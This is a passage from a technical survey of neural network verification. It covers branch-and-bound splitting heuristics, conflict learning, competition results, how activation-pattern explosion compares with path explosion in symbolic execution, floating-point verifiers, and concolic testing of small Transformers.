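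The name alpha-beta-CROWN refers to two sets of adjustable numbers. The alphas are the slopes of the lower limits on unstable ReLUs, like the λ that determined how tight the bound q ≥ −λx was in the previous section. The tool improves these slopes by gradient ascent, and it can stop early without risking a false proof because every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. The betas are weights on the conditions that the splits impose, and they allow a fixed phase to tighten bounds elsewhere in the network. For smaller networks, the tool can also use a MILP solver.

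### Choosing which neuron to split

*Learning to Split* uses its two-neuron network to show how much the first choice matters. The network computes

y = −max(0, 2x₁) + max(0, x₁ − x₂),

with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and outputs of −0.5 or less are unwanted. If the verifier splits the first neuron, the "off" half has x₁ ≤ 0. The second neuron must then be off too, so y = 0 and the verifier can discard this half at once. If it splits the second neuron first, it can discard neither half, and the first neuron remains unstable in the half where the second is off.

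Verifiers use heuristics to choose which neurons to split. Polarity prioritizes neurons whose lower and upper bounds are about equally far from zero. BaBSR estimates how much each split would tighten the bounds. Pseudo-impact, which is specific to Marabou, tracks how much splitting each neuron has helped so far. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), the standard choice in alpha-beta-CROWN, uses BaBSR to shortlist neurons, then tries splitting each one before choosing.

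Davis and colleagues extend this trial to two levels of splits. Because it takes more time, they use it only for the first few splits, where a bad choice affects the whole tree below. In Marabou, they score a trial split by how many other neurons it settles. If it settles a neurons in one half and b in the other, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that settles five neurons on each side scores about 2.3, while one that settles nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because the verifier has to finish both halves.

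*Learning to Split* replaces the fixed rule with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy takes as input the current bounds, the phases fixed so far and the scores of several heuristics, and it chooses a neuron and the phase to explore first. It first learns to imitate the existing heuristics. After that, each choice receives a penalty equal to the number of splits below it divided by the number in a full tree, which is 2ᵏ − 1 for k unsettled neurons.

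The table compares each method with the existing heuristic that solved the most queries in the same tests.

| Method | Verifier | Queries | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | Marabou | 235 on activation patterns (NAP) | 30 | 47 |
| Lookahead | Marabou | 120 on networks for computer systems (NN4Sys) | 82 | 94 |
| Lookahead | alpha-beta-CROWN | 200 on TinyImageNet photographs | 129 | 130 |
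| Learned policy | Marabou | 170 on ACAS Xu safety | 145 | 147 |
| Learned policy | Marabou | 2,970 on ACAS Xu robustness | 2,826 | 2,848 |

Lookahead produced large gains on only two benchmarks. On four sets of MNIST networks in Marabou, it changed the number of solved queries by between −3 and +11. In alpha-beta-CROWN, it mainly saved time, with average speed-ups of 15% to 24% on UNSAT queries that needed branch and bound. On easy queries, lookahead usually takes more time than it saves. One NAP query slowed from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, while a hard NN4Sys query sped up from 538 seconds to 66.

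The learned policy reduced the average time by 5.88% to 56.20%, but the largest reduction was relative to pseudo-impact, the weakest heuristic in those tests. On the ACAS Xu safety queries, it saved an average of 79 seconds over Polarity. The total saving was about 3.7 hours, more than the two hours needed for training. Training saves time overall only when there are many queries about similar networks, and the experiments did not test whether the policy transfers to other architectures.

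### Choosing where to search next

The order of the subproblems matters if a counterexample exists, because the search can stop as soon as it finds one. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) ranks subproblems by how likely they are to contain one. Its tool, Oliva, estimates this from how far the relaxed output violates the property and how many splits the subproblem already has. More splits make a false alarm less likely.

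In the Oliva paper's example, the root's relaxation violates the property by 2.1, and its two halves violate it by 2.0 and 1.8. A breadth-first search splits both halves before it finds a real counterexample. Oliva splits the half with the larger violation first, finds a counterexample there and avoids two subproblems.

On 690 queries, Oliva was up to 25 times as fast as existing tools on MNIST networks and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10 networks. The gains were largest on queries with a counterexample. If none exists, the verifier has to discard every subproblem, so changing their order saves little time. A greedy order can get stuck in a part of the tree that only looks promising, so one version of Oliva occasionally picks a lower-ranked subproblem, especially early in the search.

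*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) saves time on UNSAT queries too, by skipping some bound computations. On each branch, the verifier must find the point at which enough neurons are fixed for a proof. Ordinary branch and bound computes bounds after every split. The paper's tool, BMINER, instead fixes several neurons at once in growing steps until a proof succeeds, then uses binary search to find the earliest point on the branch where it would have succeeded.

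Binary search requires the bound to improve with each split. In alpha-beta-CROWN, the bound can get worse because the tool chooses new slopes for each subproblem. Ren and colleagues tested this on five networks. For four of them, the bound never got worse on at least 97% of branches, and for the fifth, it never got worse on 72.3%. BMINER reduced the average time by 17% to 30% on 500 queries.

### Learning from conflicts

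When a symbolic execution engine finds an infeasible prefix, it drops every path that begins with that prefix. A verifier can also record the failure for use elsewhere. For example, if it discards a subproblem in which neuron 1 is off and neuron 2 is on, it can store the conflict clause "neuron 1 is on or neuron 2 is off", which every counterexample must satisfy. A conflict is broader than an infeasible path, because inputs with these phases may exist as long as none of them produces an unwanted output.

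A clause that lists the whole decision trail prunes nothing in the rest of the same tree, because every other branch took the opposite phase at one of those splits and so already satisfies the clause. The clause saves work only if the verifier shortens it or reuses it in another query.

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes how two existing techniques turn conflicts into constraints for the rest of the search. One of them, PICID, which Marabou uses, starts from a certificate of infeasibility, a weighted sum of the subproblem's inequalities that gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. Splits that contributed nothing to the sum can be left out of the constraint.

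BICCOS, which alpha-beta-CROWN uses, writes the conflict as a linear inequality. If neurons 1 and 2 cannot be on while neuron 3 is off, the phase variables must satisfy

a₁ + a₂ − a₃ ≤ 1.

Only the forbidden combination, out of the eight possible combinations of phases, violates this inequality, with a sum of 2. The inequality also excludes some of the fractional values that a relaxation allows, such as a₁ = a₂ = 0.9 and a₃ = 0, so it can tighten bounds before the verifier splits any of the three neurons.

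Davis and Wu fix each unstable neuron on and then off before the search, rather than waiting for conflicts, and use quick bounds to see which other neurons this settles. In the six-neuron network from the earlier sections, this would show that neuron 5 is on whenever neuron 2 is on. A conflict that lists both as on can then drop neuron 5. A SAT solver, which handles formulas made of true-or-false variables, combines these facts and can sometimes discard a subproblem without computing any bounds.

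With a limit of 20 minutes per query, this raised the number of UNSAT answers from Marabou by up to 34%:

| Benchmark | UNSAT before | UNSAT after | SAT before | SAT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 |
| MNIST | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 |
| SafeNLP (sentence classification) | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 |

The drop in SAT answers on SafeNLP probably occurs because the method changes the search order, which can by chance delay finding a counterexample. In alpha-beta-CROWN, which had a stronger baseline, the method added one to four UNSAT answers on each of four image benchmarks.

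Elsaleh and colleagues instead reuse conflicts from earlier queries. They proved this is sound if both queries concern the same network and the new input region X and unwanted output region Y lie inside the old ones. If no input in the old X can reach the old Y with certain phases, then no input in the new X can reach the new Y with those phases.

The two-neuron network shows why both conditions matter. When outputs of −0.5 or less are unwanted, the verifier learns a clause requiring the first neuron to be on. The clause remains valid if the range of x₁ shrinks or the limit drops to −0.8. But if the limit rises to 0, the input (−1, 0) becomes a counterexample with the first neuron off, and the clause would wrongly exclude it.

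They added this reuse to Marabou and tested it on three tasks. The first used binary search to find the largest change to an MNIST image that provably leaves its label the same. A query can reuse conflicts only from queries that allowed larger changes. For 1,000 images, the average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number solved rose from 160 to 185.

The second task was a set of 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft. When the verifier times out on a query, it cuts the input region in half. Each half lies inside the original region, so every conflict found there still applies to both halves. The average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up.

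The third task was to find a small set of pixels that guarantees a traffic sign's label. For 930 of the 1,000 images, there were no conflicts to reuse. For the other 70, conflict reuse reduced the average set size only from 848.5 pixels to 844.2, although it usually reached small sets sooner.

### What current verifiers can decide

The annual verification competition compares tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. By July 2026 the track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and Ladner and colleagues give results for 13 tools. alpha-beta-CROWN came first, answering 3,164 queries (94%) correctly (1,982 UNSAT and 1,182 SAT).

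Vibecheck came second and answered 3,108 queries. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MILP and branch and bound. The star-set tool nnenum, which took part in fewer benchmarks, answered 1,378.

One entrant, SuperSimple, runs an attack to look for counterexamples and then computes optimized bounds for the whole query, without ever splitting it. The table compares its UNSAT answers with those of alpha-beta-CROWN to show how much a verifier can prove this way.

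| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Decided by alpha-beta-CROWN | UNSAT, alpha-beta-CROWN | UNSAT, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 418 | 161 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 139 | 54 |
| ReluSplitter | 13,000 to 625,000 | 120 | 120 | 96 | 28 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 150 | 121 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 127 | 0 |
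| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 139 | 0 |

Proofs on the malware networks needed almost no splitting, although some of these networks have over a hundred times as many parameters as the ACAS Xu networks. Most proofs on the ACAS Xu networks needed more than a single bound. The zeros for the two photograph benchmarks are partly because their creators had removed queries that a simpler form of bound propagation could already prove.

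The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 properties, which allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. On much smaller networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, it decided only 152 of 180 queries. The comparison is uneven because the VGG-16 queries had an average time limit of 20 minutes and the others 30 seconds. Still, it shows that parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

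Progress since Reluplex is clearest on ACAS Xu. Three tools decided all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, and alpha-beta-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. The Marabou experiments with learned splitting, which ran on one processor core without a GPU, left 23 of 170 queries undecided after an hour each. Better splitting in those experiments therefore improved a slower verifier.

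One of the hardest benchmarks for the leading tools used the six classifiers trained with interval bounds. Its creator chose 60 queries of varying difficulty, including some that had already timed out after 1,000 seconds. alpha-beta-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 queries, and Vibecheck decided 33.

Verifiers can also have bugs, and a single wrong bound can cause a verifier to discard a subproblem that contains a counterexample. To test for this, SoundnessBench includes queries with counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. alpha-beta-CROWN answered 59 of the benchmark's 60 queries correctly and received a penalty on the other. The competition requires a concrete input as evidence for every SAT answer but does not yet require a checkable proof for UNSAT.

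## How pattern explosion differs from path explosion

A program and a network can have the same number of paths and still pose different problems. *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024) describes a loop that counts the 1s in a 32-bit number. The loop tests one bit at a time, so it has 2³² paths. Off-the-shelf symbolic execution engines fail to verify it. A single layer of 32 ReLUs with 32 inputs can also have 2³² activation patterns. But each test in the program reads only one bit, so the result is a sum of 32 terms that are each 0 or 1, whereas each ReLU in the network normally depends on all 32 inputs.

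### Number and length of paths

A feedforward network with N ReLUs has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, and every path through the translated program contains exactly N tests. A program with loops, such as King's procedure for raising x to the power y, can have infinitely many paths, with no limit on their length.

An exhaustive search of a feedforward network therefore always ends eventually. For programs, Urban and Miné note that no tool can decide correctness in every case. Bounded model checking avoids endless searches by checking only runs up to a fixed length, so it cannot rule out later errors. A verifier for feedforward networks needs no such limit. It can also safely use depth-first search, which in a program can get stuck following one loop indefinitely.

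### What a path condition contains

Memory accesses can cause forks in a program even where the code has no if-statement. In an example from Baldoni and colleagues, a program writes 5 to position i of a two-element array and then reads position j. If i and j are unknown, the engine has to consider four cases, because the write and the read could each use either position. With larger data structures, an unknown address could refer to any cell in memory. Neural network code also uses arrays, but the positions depend on loop counters and not on the input, so this kind of fork does not occur. The network also makes no system calls whose effects the engine would have to model.

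The arithmetic is also simpler in a ReLU network, because every path condition is linear. Baldoni and colleagues report that in one group's experiments on programs, most solver timeouts came from division and remainder operations on symbolic values. That group's engine postponed such constraints, followed both branches, and checked a path's feasibility only after it reached a state of interest. A verifier for ReLU networks has no such constraints to postpone.

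These conditions are long, however. A branch in a program typically compares a few variables, whereas the path condition for a network with 784 input pixels and 1,000 ReLUs can have 784,000 coefficients when written in terms of the pixels. Each condition is easy to decide in theory, but solving millions of them still takes a verifier a lot of time.

### Branches that depend on every input

Symbolic execution engines often save work by dividing a path condition into groups of constraints that share no variables. To check a new branch, the engine solves only the group that contains the branch's variables. Baldoni and colleagues write that independent branches are frequent in real programs.

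The 20 side-by-side copies of the two-ReLU network in the previous section have 1,048,576 paths in total, and branch and bound needed that many leaves to prove that the sum S is at most 0. But no two copies share an input, so the largest value of S is the sum of the largest values for the separate copies. Each copy has two paths, so solving the copies separately takes only 40 linear programs.

Few real networks can be divided like this. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes every input, so all the constraints belong to one group. The constraints in a convolutional layer can also form one group, even though each neuron takes only a few inputs, because those inputs overlap. In Albarghouthi's example, one neuron takes x₁ and x₂, the next takes x₂ and x₃, and the last takes x₃ and x₄. The first and last neurons share no input, but each shares one with the middle neuron, which links all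 three constraints.

Function summaries also rely on repetition that networks mostly lack. When a program calls a function many times, an engine can record a formula for each path through the function, join these formulas with "or", and reuse the result at every call. A feedforward network runs each layer once per input, and each layer usually has its own weights, so there is little to reuse. The ReLU is an exception, and its summary is the two-case SMT encoding from the section on merging. A list of all feasible paths, like the one Böing and colleagues checked against a property, in effect summarizes the whole network, and a verifier can reuse it for other queries.

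### Branches without names

Developers can usually tell what a branch in handwritten code is for by reading its condition, and can then tell the engine to ignore it or concentrate on it. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out that a network learns its rules from data, and even its developers mostly do not know what those rules are.

Random testing is unlikely to reveal that a program fails only on the input 0xdeadbeef, or that a network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. A programmer can find the unusual number by reading the source code, but the network contains only weights, with no line of code that checks for a red nose. A user can still exclude some inputs by choosing a smaller input region X, much as symbolic execution engines use preconditions such as a known length for an input buffer. But the user cannot select a branch by its meaning unless someone has first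 worked out what the neurons respond to.

Line coverage is uninformative for a related reason. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Branch coverage can fail in the same way. If one function with one if-statement computes every ReLU, an input that turns one neuron on and another off covers both branches. A tester has to count the branches separately for each neuron, as the neuron-level criteria in the section on concolic testing do.

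### Crossing from one path to the next

Suppose two neighbouring activation regions differ only in neuron i. The earlier layers have the same phases in both, so the neuron's pre-activation gᵢ is the same affine function on both sides. The later layers also have the same phases, so switching the neuron on adds a constant multiple of gᵢ to each output:

f_on(**x**) − f_off(**x**) = **c**·gᵢ(**x**),

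where **c** is a constant vector. On the border gᵢ is zero, so the two functions agree there. In the six-neuron network, the patterns 110110 and 110010 differ only in neuron 4, and their outputs are −x and −y. The difference is y − x, which is exactly the pre-activation of neuron 4.

The two sides of a branch in a program can do unrelated things. One might return a number and the other delete a file.

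This difference helps explain why relaxation works so well for networks. For a ReLU whose pre-activation lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the triangle relaxation is furthest from the true output at zero, where the error can be as large as −lu/(u − l). This is at most a quarter of the width u − l, so narrowing the range reduces the error. By contrast, if a program returns 0 when z ≤ 0 and 5 otherwise, any convex set that contains both cases also allows every output between 0 and 5, however narrow the range of z around zero.

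Continuity also lets testers search with gradients. DeepXplore adjusts an input step by step to activate more neurons and to make similar networks give different answers. On average, it found an input that revealed an error in less than a second on a laptop. A gradient doesn't help find 0xdeadbeef, because the program behaves the same way for all other numbers, including those right next to it.

Although the network's scores are continuous, its label can change abruptly when another score becomes the highest. The scores can also change quickly as the input changes.

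### Which tactics carried over

Researchers have tried most of the standard remedies for path explosion on networks, with mixed results:

| Tactic | Use in programs | Use in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Search heuristics | Choose which unfinished path to continue | Also choose which neuron to split |
| State merging | Join selected paths exactly | Relax all unstable neurons at the start |
| Function summaries | Reuse results for repeated calls | Mainly for the ReLU itself, or for a whole network across queries |
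| Slicing | Remove code that cannot affect the target | Remove later layers and neurons that are always off |
| Bounding loops | Limit the number of passes | Unnecessary in feedforward networks |
| Separating constraints | Solve independent groups one at a time | Rarely possible |
| Learning from failed paths | Mark places in the code from which no error can follow | Store conflict clauses |

Search heuristics carried over because both kinds of search have too many branches to explore in full. Some heuristics for programs measure how close a run came to taking a new branch. If the branch requires a = c, the engine can use |a − c| as the distance and continue from the run where it is smallest. DeepConcolic similarly looks for the test that brings an inactive neuron closest to switching on.

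Branch and bound can also choose the order in which it splits neurons, whereas a program's tests have a fixed order. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) trained a graph neural network to choose the next neuron. This cut the average number of branches by more than 50% on each of the easy, medium and difficult query sets. A version that kept learning during verification needed fewer branches than the standard version on 61.52% of 1,666 queries.

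Merging is the technique that changed most between programs and neural networks. Symbolic execution engines for programs merge selected paths exactly, while branch and bound starts with an approximate merge of all the paths. This approximation is practical because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, so the error shrinks as the verifier narrows the bounds.

Slicing starts from a target, such as a line that reports an error, and removes every instruction that cannot affect it. In a fully connected network, slicing keeps every layer before the target neuron, so it removes no hidden layers when the target is an output score. Slicing becomes more useful once the verifier has computed bounds, because it can then remove every neuron that is off throughout the input region.

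### Network code in general software verifiers

Most network verifiers treat numbers as exact reals, so their proofs may not hold for the rounded arithmetic of the actual code. General software verifiers can analyse that code directly, including the rounding. For example, the output of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 near x = 15.000003.

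Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) tested how well software verifiers handle such code in *NeuroCodeBench*. They translated 32 small networks into C and wrote 607 properties about the networks and the mathematical functions they use. They then ran six leading tools from SV-COMP, the annual software verification competition, for up to 900 seconds per property. All six gave many incorrect answers relative to correct ones. About half of the "unknown" results were timeouts on the larger networks.

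The second version of the benchmark has 912 queries with known answers, 450 safe and 462 unsafe. They range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight verifiers on it, again for up to 900 seconds per query:

| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
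|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the queries correctly and 3% incorrectly. PeSCo made the most dangerous kind of error, declaring ten unsafe programs safe. The other incorrect answers were false alarms. CBMC answered "unsafe" 426 times and was right 305 times, so luck may account for part of its lead.

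The tools did best on single layers with two to ten values, solving 42% of the queries on average. On whole networks, they averaged below 10% in every category. Two categories came from the 2022 competition for network verifiers, and their networks had at most 512 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 queries about networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the other seven tools solved none. No tool solved any of the 35 queries about networks that estimate probability densities. Specialized verifiers had already answered these queries for exact arithmetic, and the benchmark uses their answers as the expected ones. When Manino and colleagues reran the counterexamples on the C code, those for 206 of the 208 unsafe queries still worked.

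The number of paths cannot explain all of these failures. One category contains 16 single-input ReLU networks that approximate a polynomial. The widest has one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, so in exact arithmetic it has at most 1,025 activation patterns. Each query covers only an interval of width 0.1, which probably contains far fewer. Yet ESBMC solved 6 of the category's 96 queries, and CBMC solved 45. Manino and colleagues had found the correct answers by running each network on every 32-bit number from −2 to 3.

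The arithmetic is a more likely obstacle, because the solver has to model the rounding of every addition and multiplication. Manino and colleagues cite an earlier study in which software verifiers were used to try to prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms give the same result. The verifiers failed once the inputs were larger than 10 × 10 × 10, even though multiplying matrices requires no branches that depend on the data.

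Path counts may matter more in another category, where each network encodes a logical formula and penalizes violated clauses, much as in Stargalla and colleagues' hardness proof. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂", a neuron computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). A counterexample is an input that satisfies the whole formula. The formulas have between 5 and 144 variables. ESBMC solved all 12 queries with five variables, four of those with eight, and none of the larger ones. Safe queries took much longer than unsafe ones and were the first to time out.

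Translating networks into C also brings back the problem of external code. Many activation functions call the C mathematics library, and the verifiers often lack precise models of its functions. Manino and colleagues therefore added the source code of one such library, MUSL, to the 180 queries that use these functions. This removed almost all the incorrect answers from CBMC and Pinaka with little effect on the number of correct ones. CPAChecker and PeSCo gave many more answers, but most of them were wrong.

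The benchmark has helped developers find bugs in their tools. Manino and colleagues, who also work on ESBMC, found that an error in one of its algorithms had caused many false "safe" answers. After the benchmark's first release, ESBMC's incorrect answers on the 912 queries fell from 295 to none. Its later progress was uneven, with 162 correct answers from the 2024 version, 231 correct and ten incorrect from the 2025 version, and 114 correct and none incorrect from the 2026 version. To make software verifiers scale better, Manino and colleagues plan to adapt branch and bound and linear relaxations to floating-point arithmetic.

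### Networks with loops

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some of its computed values over to the next step. Albarghouthi points out that the number of steps is the length of the input, so it is known before the network runs. For a sequence of length T, a verifier can unroll the loop into T copies of the network in a row, which form an ordinary feedforward network.

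Unrolling quickly leads to many patterns. Consider a network with a single ReLU that computes

hₜ = max(0, hₜ₋₁/2 + xₜ),

where h₀ = 0 and each input xₜ is between −1 and 1. At every step the ReLU can be either on or off, whatever its earlier phases were. A sequence of length T therefore has 2ᵀ feasible patterns, and a proof for that length leaves longer sequences unchecked.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) uses a remedy from program analysis, the invariant, which is a property that is true at the start and remains true after every step. In the example, h ≤ 2 is an invariant. It holds for h₀ = 0, and if hₜ₋₁ is at most 2, then hₜ is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2. Checking that a step preserves the bound is a verification query about one ReLU, and the result covers sequences of every length. The paper's implementation passes such queries to Marabou and scales far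 better than unrolling. Finding a useful invariant is the hard part, as it is for programs, so the search is limited to invariants that fit predefined templates.

A feedforward network can also be part of a loop. When it controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, which becomes the network's next input. Urban and Miné describe work by Scheibler and colleagues that applied bounded model checking to a network balancing a pole on a moving cart. The method could handle only a few steps and very basic safety properties.

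Language models also generate text in a loop. On each run, the model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The number of runs therefore depends on which tokens the program picks, whereas the number of steps in a simple recurrent network depends only on the length of the input. If each run involved N ReLUs, a limit of T runs would keep the number of patterns finite, but the upper bound would be 2ᴺᵀ. If the program picks tokens at random, the random numbers act as additional inputs.

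Picking a token also breaks continuity. A small change to the scores can put a different token first, so the next run starts from a different text and everything after it may change. A convex relaxation covering both continuations would have the same problem as it does for the program that returns either 0 or 5, because narrowing the range of scores around a tie would not bring the two texts closer together.

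## Smooth activations, softmax and attention

An activation pattern fixes an affine function only because a ReLU has two linear pieces. Many language models use smooth activation functions instead, and their attention layers multiply together values that all depend on the input. Neither operation divides naturally into branches, so researchers have tried to approximate them, bound them, or find usable branches elsewhere in the code.

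### When the activation has no corner

The sigmoid linear unit (SiLU) is a common smooth activation:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

| Pre-activation | ReLU | Slope of ReLU | SiLU | Slope of SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | −0.0005 | −0.0004 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.0475 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0525 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9.9995 | 1.0004 |

ReLU and SiLU nearly agree at −10 and 10, but near zero SiLU outputs about half of its input, whatever the sign. When a pre-activation is positive, SiLU's slope can still be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.1, so fixing the sign of every neuron's pre-activation no longer makes the network affine.

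The sign conditions also stop being linear after the first layer. Take a network with one input x, a first neuron that computes SiLU(x), and a second neuron with pre-activation SiLU(x) + 0.2. If we require the first pre-activation to be negative and the second to be positive, the qualifying inputs are those below about −2.4 and those between about −0.54 and 0, because SiLU is below −0.2 in the gap between them. An LP solver cannot handle this condition because the inputs form two separate intervals, whereas any complete pattern of phases in a ReLU network with a single input gives only one.

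A programmer can write SiLU without an if-statement, in which case a symbolic execution engine never forks on it. A network with a million SiLUs then has a single path, whose condition is "true". But the output on that path is an expression with exponentials nested as deep as the network, which is far beyond what current solvers can decide.

### Products and exponentials in attention

A Transformer represents each token of its input as a vector, and attention layers let these vectors exchange information. From the vector of token i, an attention layer computes three others by affine maps: a query **q**ᵢ, a key **k**ᵢ and a value **v**ᵢ. It scores every pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and averages the values:

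- sᵢⱼ = **q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the query vectors
- aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₖ)), for K tokens
- output for token i = aᵢ₁**v**₁ + … + aᵢₖ**v**ₖ

An affine layer multiplies a vector that depends on the input by constant weights. The attention score sᵢⱼ multiplies a query by a key, both of which depend on the input, so it is quadratic in the input even if everything before it is affine. Softmax then divides one exponential by a sum of exponentials, so each attention weight depends on every score in its row. With two tokens and scores of 1 and 3, the attention weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and raising either score changes both. The last step multiplies these weights by values that also depend on the input.

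Many Transformers have ReLUs between their attention layers, but fixing the phases of these ReLUs leaves the network's other nonlinear operations in place. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lists the nonlinear operations in a small Transformer for images as ReLU, products, quotients, squares, square roots and exponentials.

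### Concolic testing of a Transformer

*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* applies PyCT, the Python tester from the section on concolic testing, to such a network. The paper rewrites attention as plain Python loops over single numbers because PyCT cannot track operations inside a tensor library. The SMT encoding does not support the exponential, so PyCT replaces the argument of each exponential with its concrete value from the current run. The solver therefore treats the attention weights as constants, although they change with the input. To catch the resulting errors, PyCT runs the original model on every candidate input and counts a success only if the label changes.

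With the exponentials gone, the branches in the attention block come mainly from a loop that finds the largest score in each row:

```
m = scores[t][0]
for each later position u:
    if scores[t][u] > m:
        m = scores[t][u]
```

The program subtracts m from every score in the row before it applies the exponential, which keeps the numbers from overflowing.

The paper follows one run on a toy Transformer with two tokens, each a single number. The input is (2, 1), and PyCT makes the first number symbolic as v. Apart from a common factor of 1/√2, the scores are:

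| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row for token 1 | 3v² + 6v + 3 | 6v + 6 |
| Row for token 2 | 6v + 6 | 12 |

At v = 2 the rows are (27, 18) and (18, 12), so the first entry is the maximum in both. PyCT queues the two outcomes that did not occur:

- 6v + 6 > 3v² + 6v + 3, which simplifies to −1 < v < 1
- 12 > 6v + 6, which simplifies to v < 1

If PyCT tries the second condition first, the solver may return v = −3. The new run takes the other branch in the second row, and the label changes from 9 to 8.

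Even this toy example differs from the ReLU case. The first row's maximum is in the first position when v ≤ −1 or v ≥ 1, so one outcome of a single test covers two separate intervals.

### Ranking the branches

A real image produces far more branches than PyCT can try. The one-layer Transformer in the experiments splits an image into 1,024 tokens, so each copy of the attention computation makes over a million comparisons. PyCT therefore ranks the pending branches. It estimates each neuron's influence on the prediction with SHAP, a method that measures how much the output changes when typical values replace the neuron's actual one. A branch gets the average influence of the neurons involved, and its priority is

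(1 − α)·log₁₀(influence) − α·log₁₀(L + 1),

where L is the number of earlier conditions on the path. (The tool adds a tiny constant to the influence so that the logarithm always exists.) A higher α favours short paths, which are easier to solve.

The main experiment used the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images and five models, with 900 seconds per attack. PyCT could change one input value, and an attack succeeded if it changed the model's predicted label. The experiment compared PyCT with differential evolution, a black-box search that uses only the model's outputs.

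| Model | Parameters | Labels changed, PyCT | Labels changed, black-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | 395,609 | 46 | 4 |
| Transformer, two layers | 396,769 | 54 | 8 |
| Transformer, eight attention blocks | 108,262 | 40 | 9 |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 85 | 21 |
| VGG16 | 15.0 million | 75 | 33 |
| Total (of 500) | | 300 | 75 |

Only PyCT succeeded in 236 cases, and only the black-box search succeeded in 11. Of PyCT's 300 successes, 160 were on ResNet18 and VGG16, which are convolutional networks without attention. On the Transformers, PyCT succeeded in 140 of 300 cases and the black-box search in 21. These models are tiny by current standards, and they had already misclassified some of the images. The recorded times exclude the SHAP computation.

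The ranking by influence contributed less than the paper's title suggests. On the two-layer Transformer, with up to 1,800 seconds per attack, trying branches in the order they appeared gave 56 successes, with a median time of 468 seconds. Ranking them by influence, with a penalty for path length, gave 60 successes and a median of 230 seconds. But setting α to 1, which ignores influence and considers only path length, also gave 60, with a median of 239 seconds. Influence without the length penalty gave only 40. Solving the constraints mattered much more, since putting random values into the same input position changed the label only 1% to 5% of the time.

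### Do these branches mean anything?

Subtracting m leaves the softmax unchanged in exact arithmetic, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. A programmer could subtract a fixed constant, or nothing, and compute the same function without any comparisons. The branches that PyCT explores are therefore a by-product of preventing overflow. Whether a ReLU produces a branch also depends on the code, but the function itself has two cases.

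The comparisons determine which token gets the largest weight in each row. An input that changes which token that is may well change the prediction, so the comparisons are reasonable places to search.

However, the row maxima are poor at dividing inputs into groups that the network treats alike. In the toy example, the first token's weight in its own row is 0.5 at v = 1 and 0.998 at v = 2, although both inputs follow the same path. At v = 1, the maximum is about to move to the other entry, but the two weights are equal and vary smoothly, so the network's function does not change abruptly there. A test suite that covered every outcome of every row maximum could still miss most of the variation in the attention weights.

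### Approximating a smooth function with straight pieces

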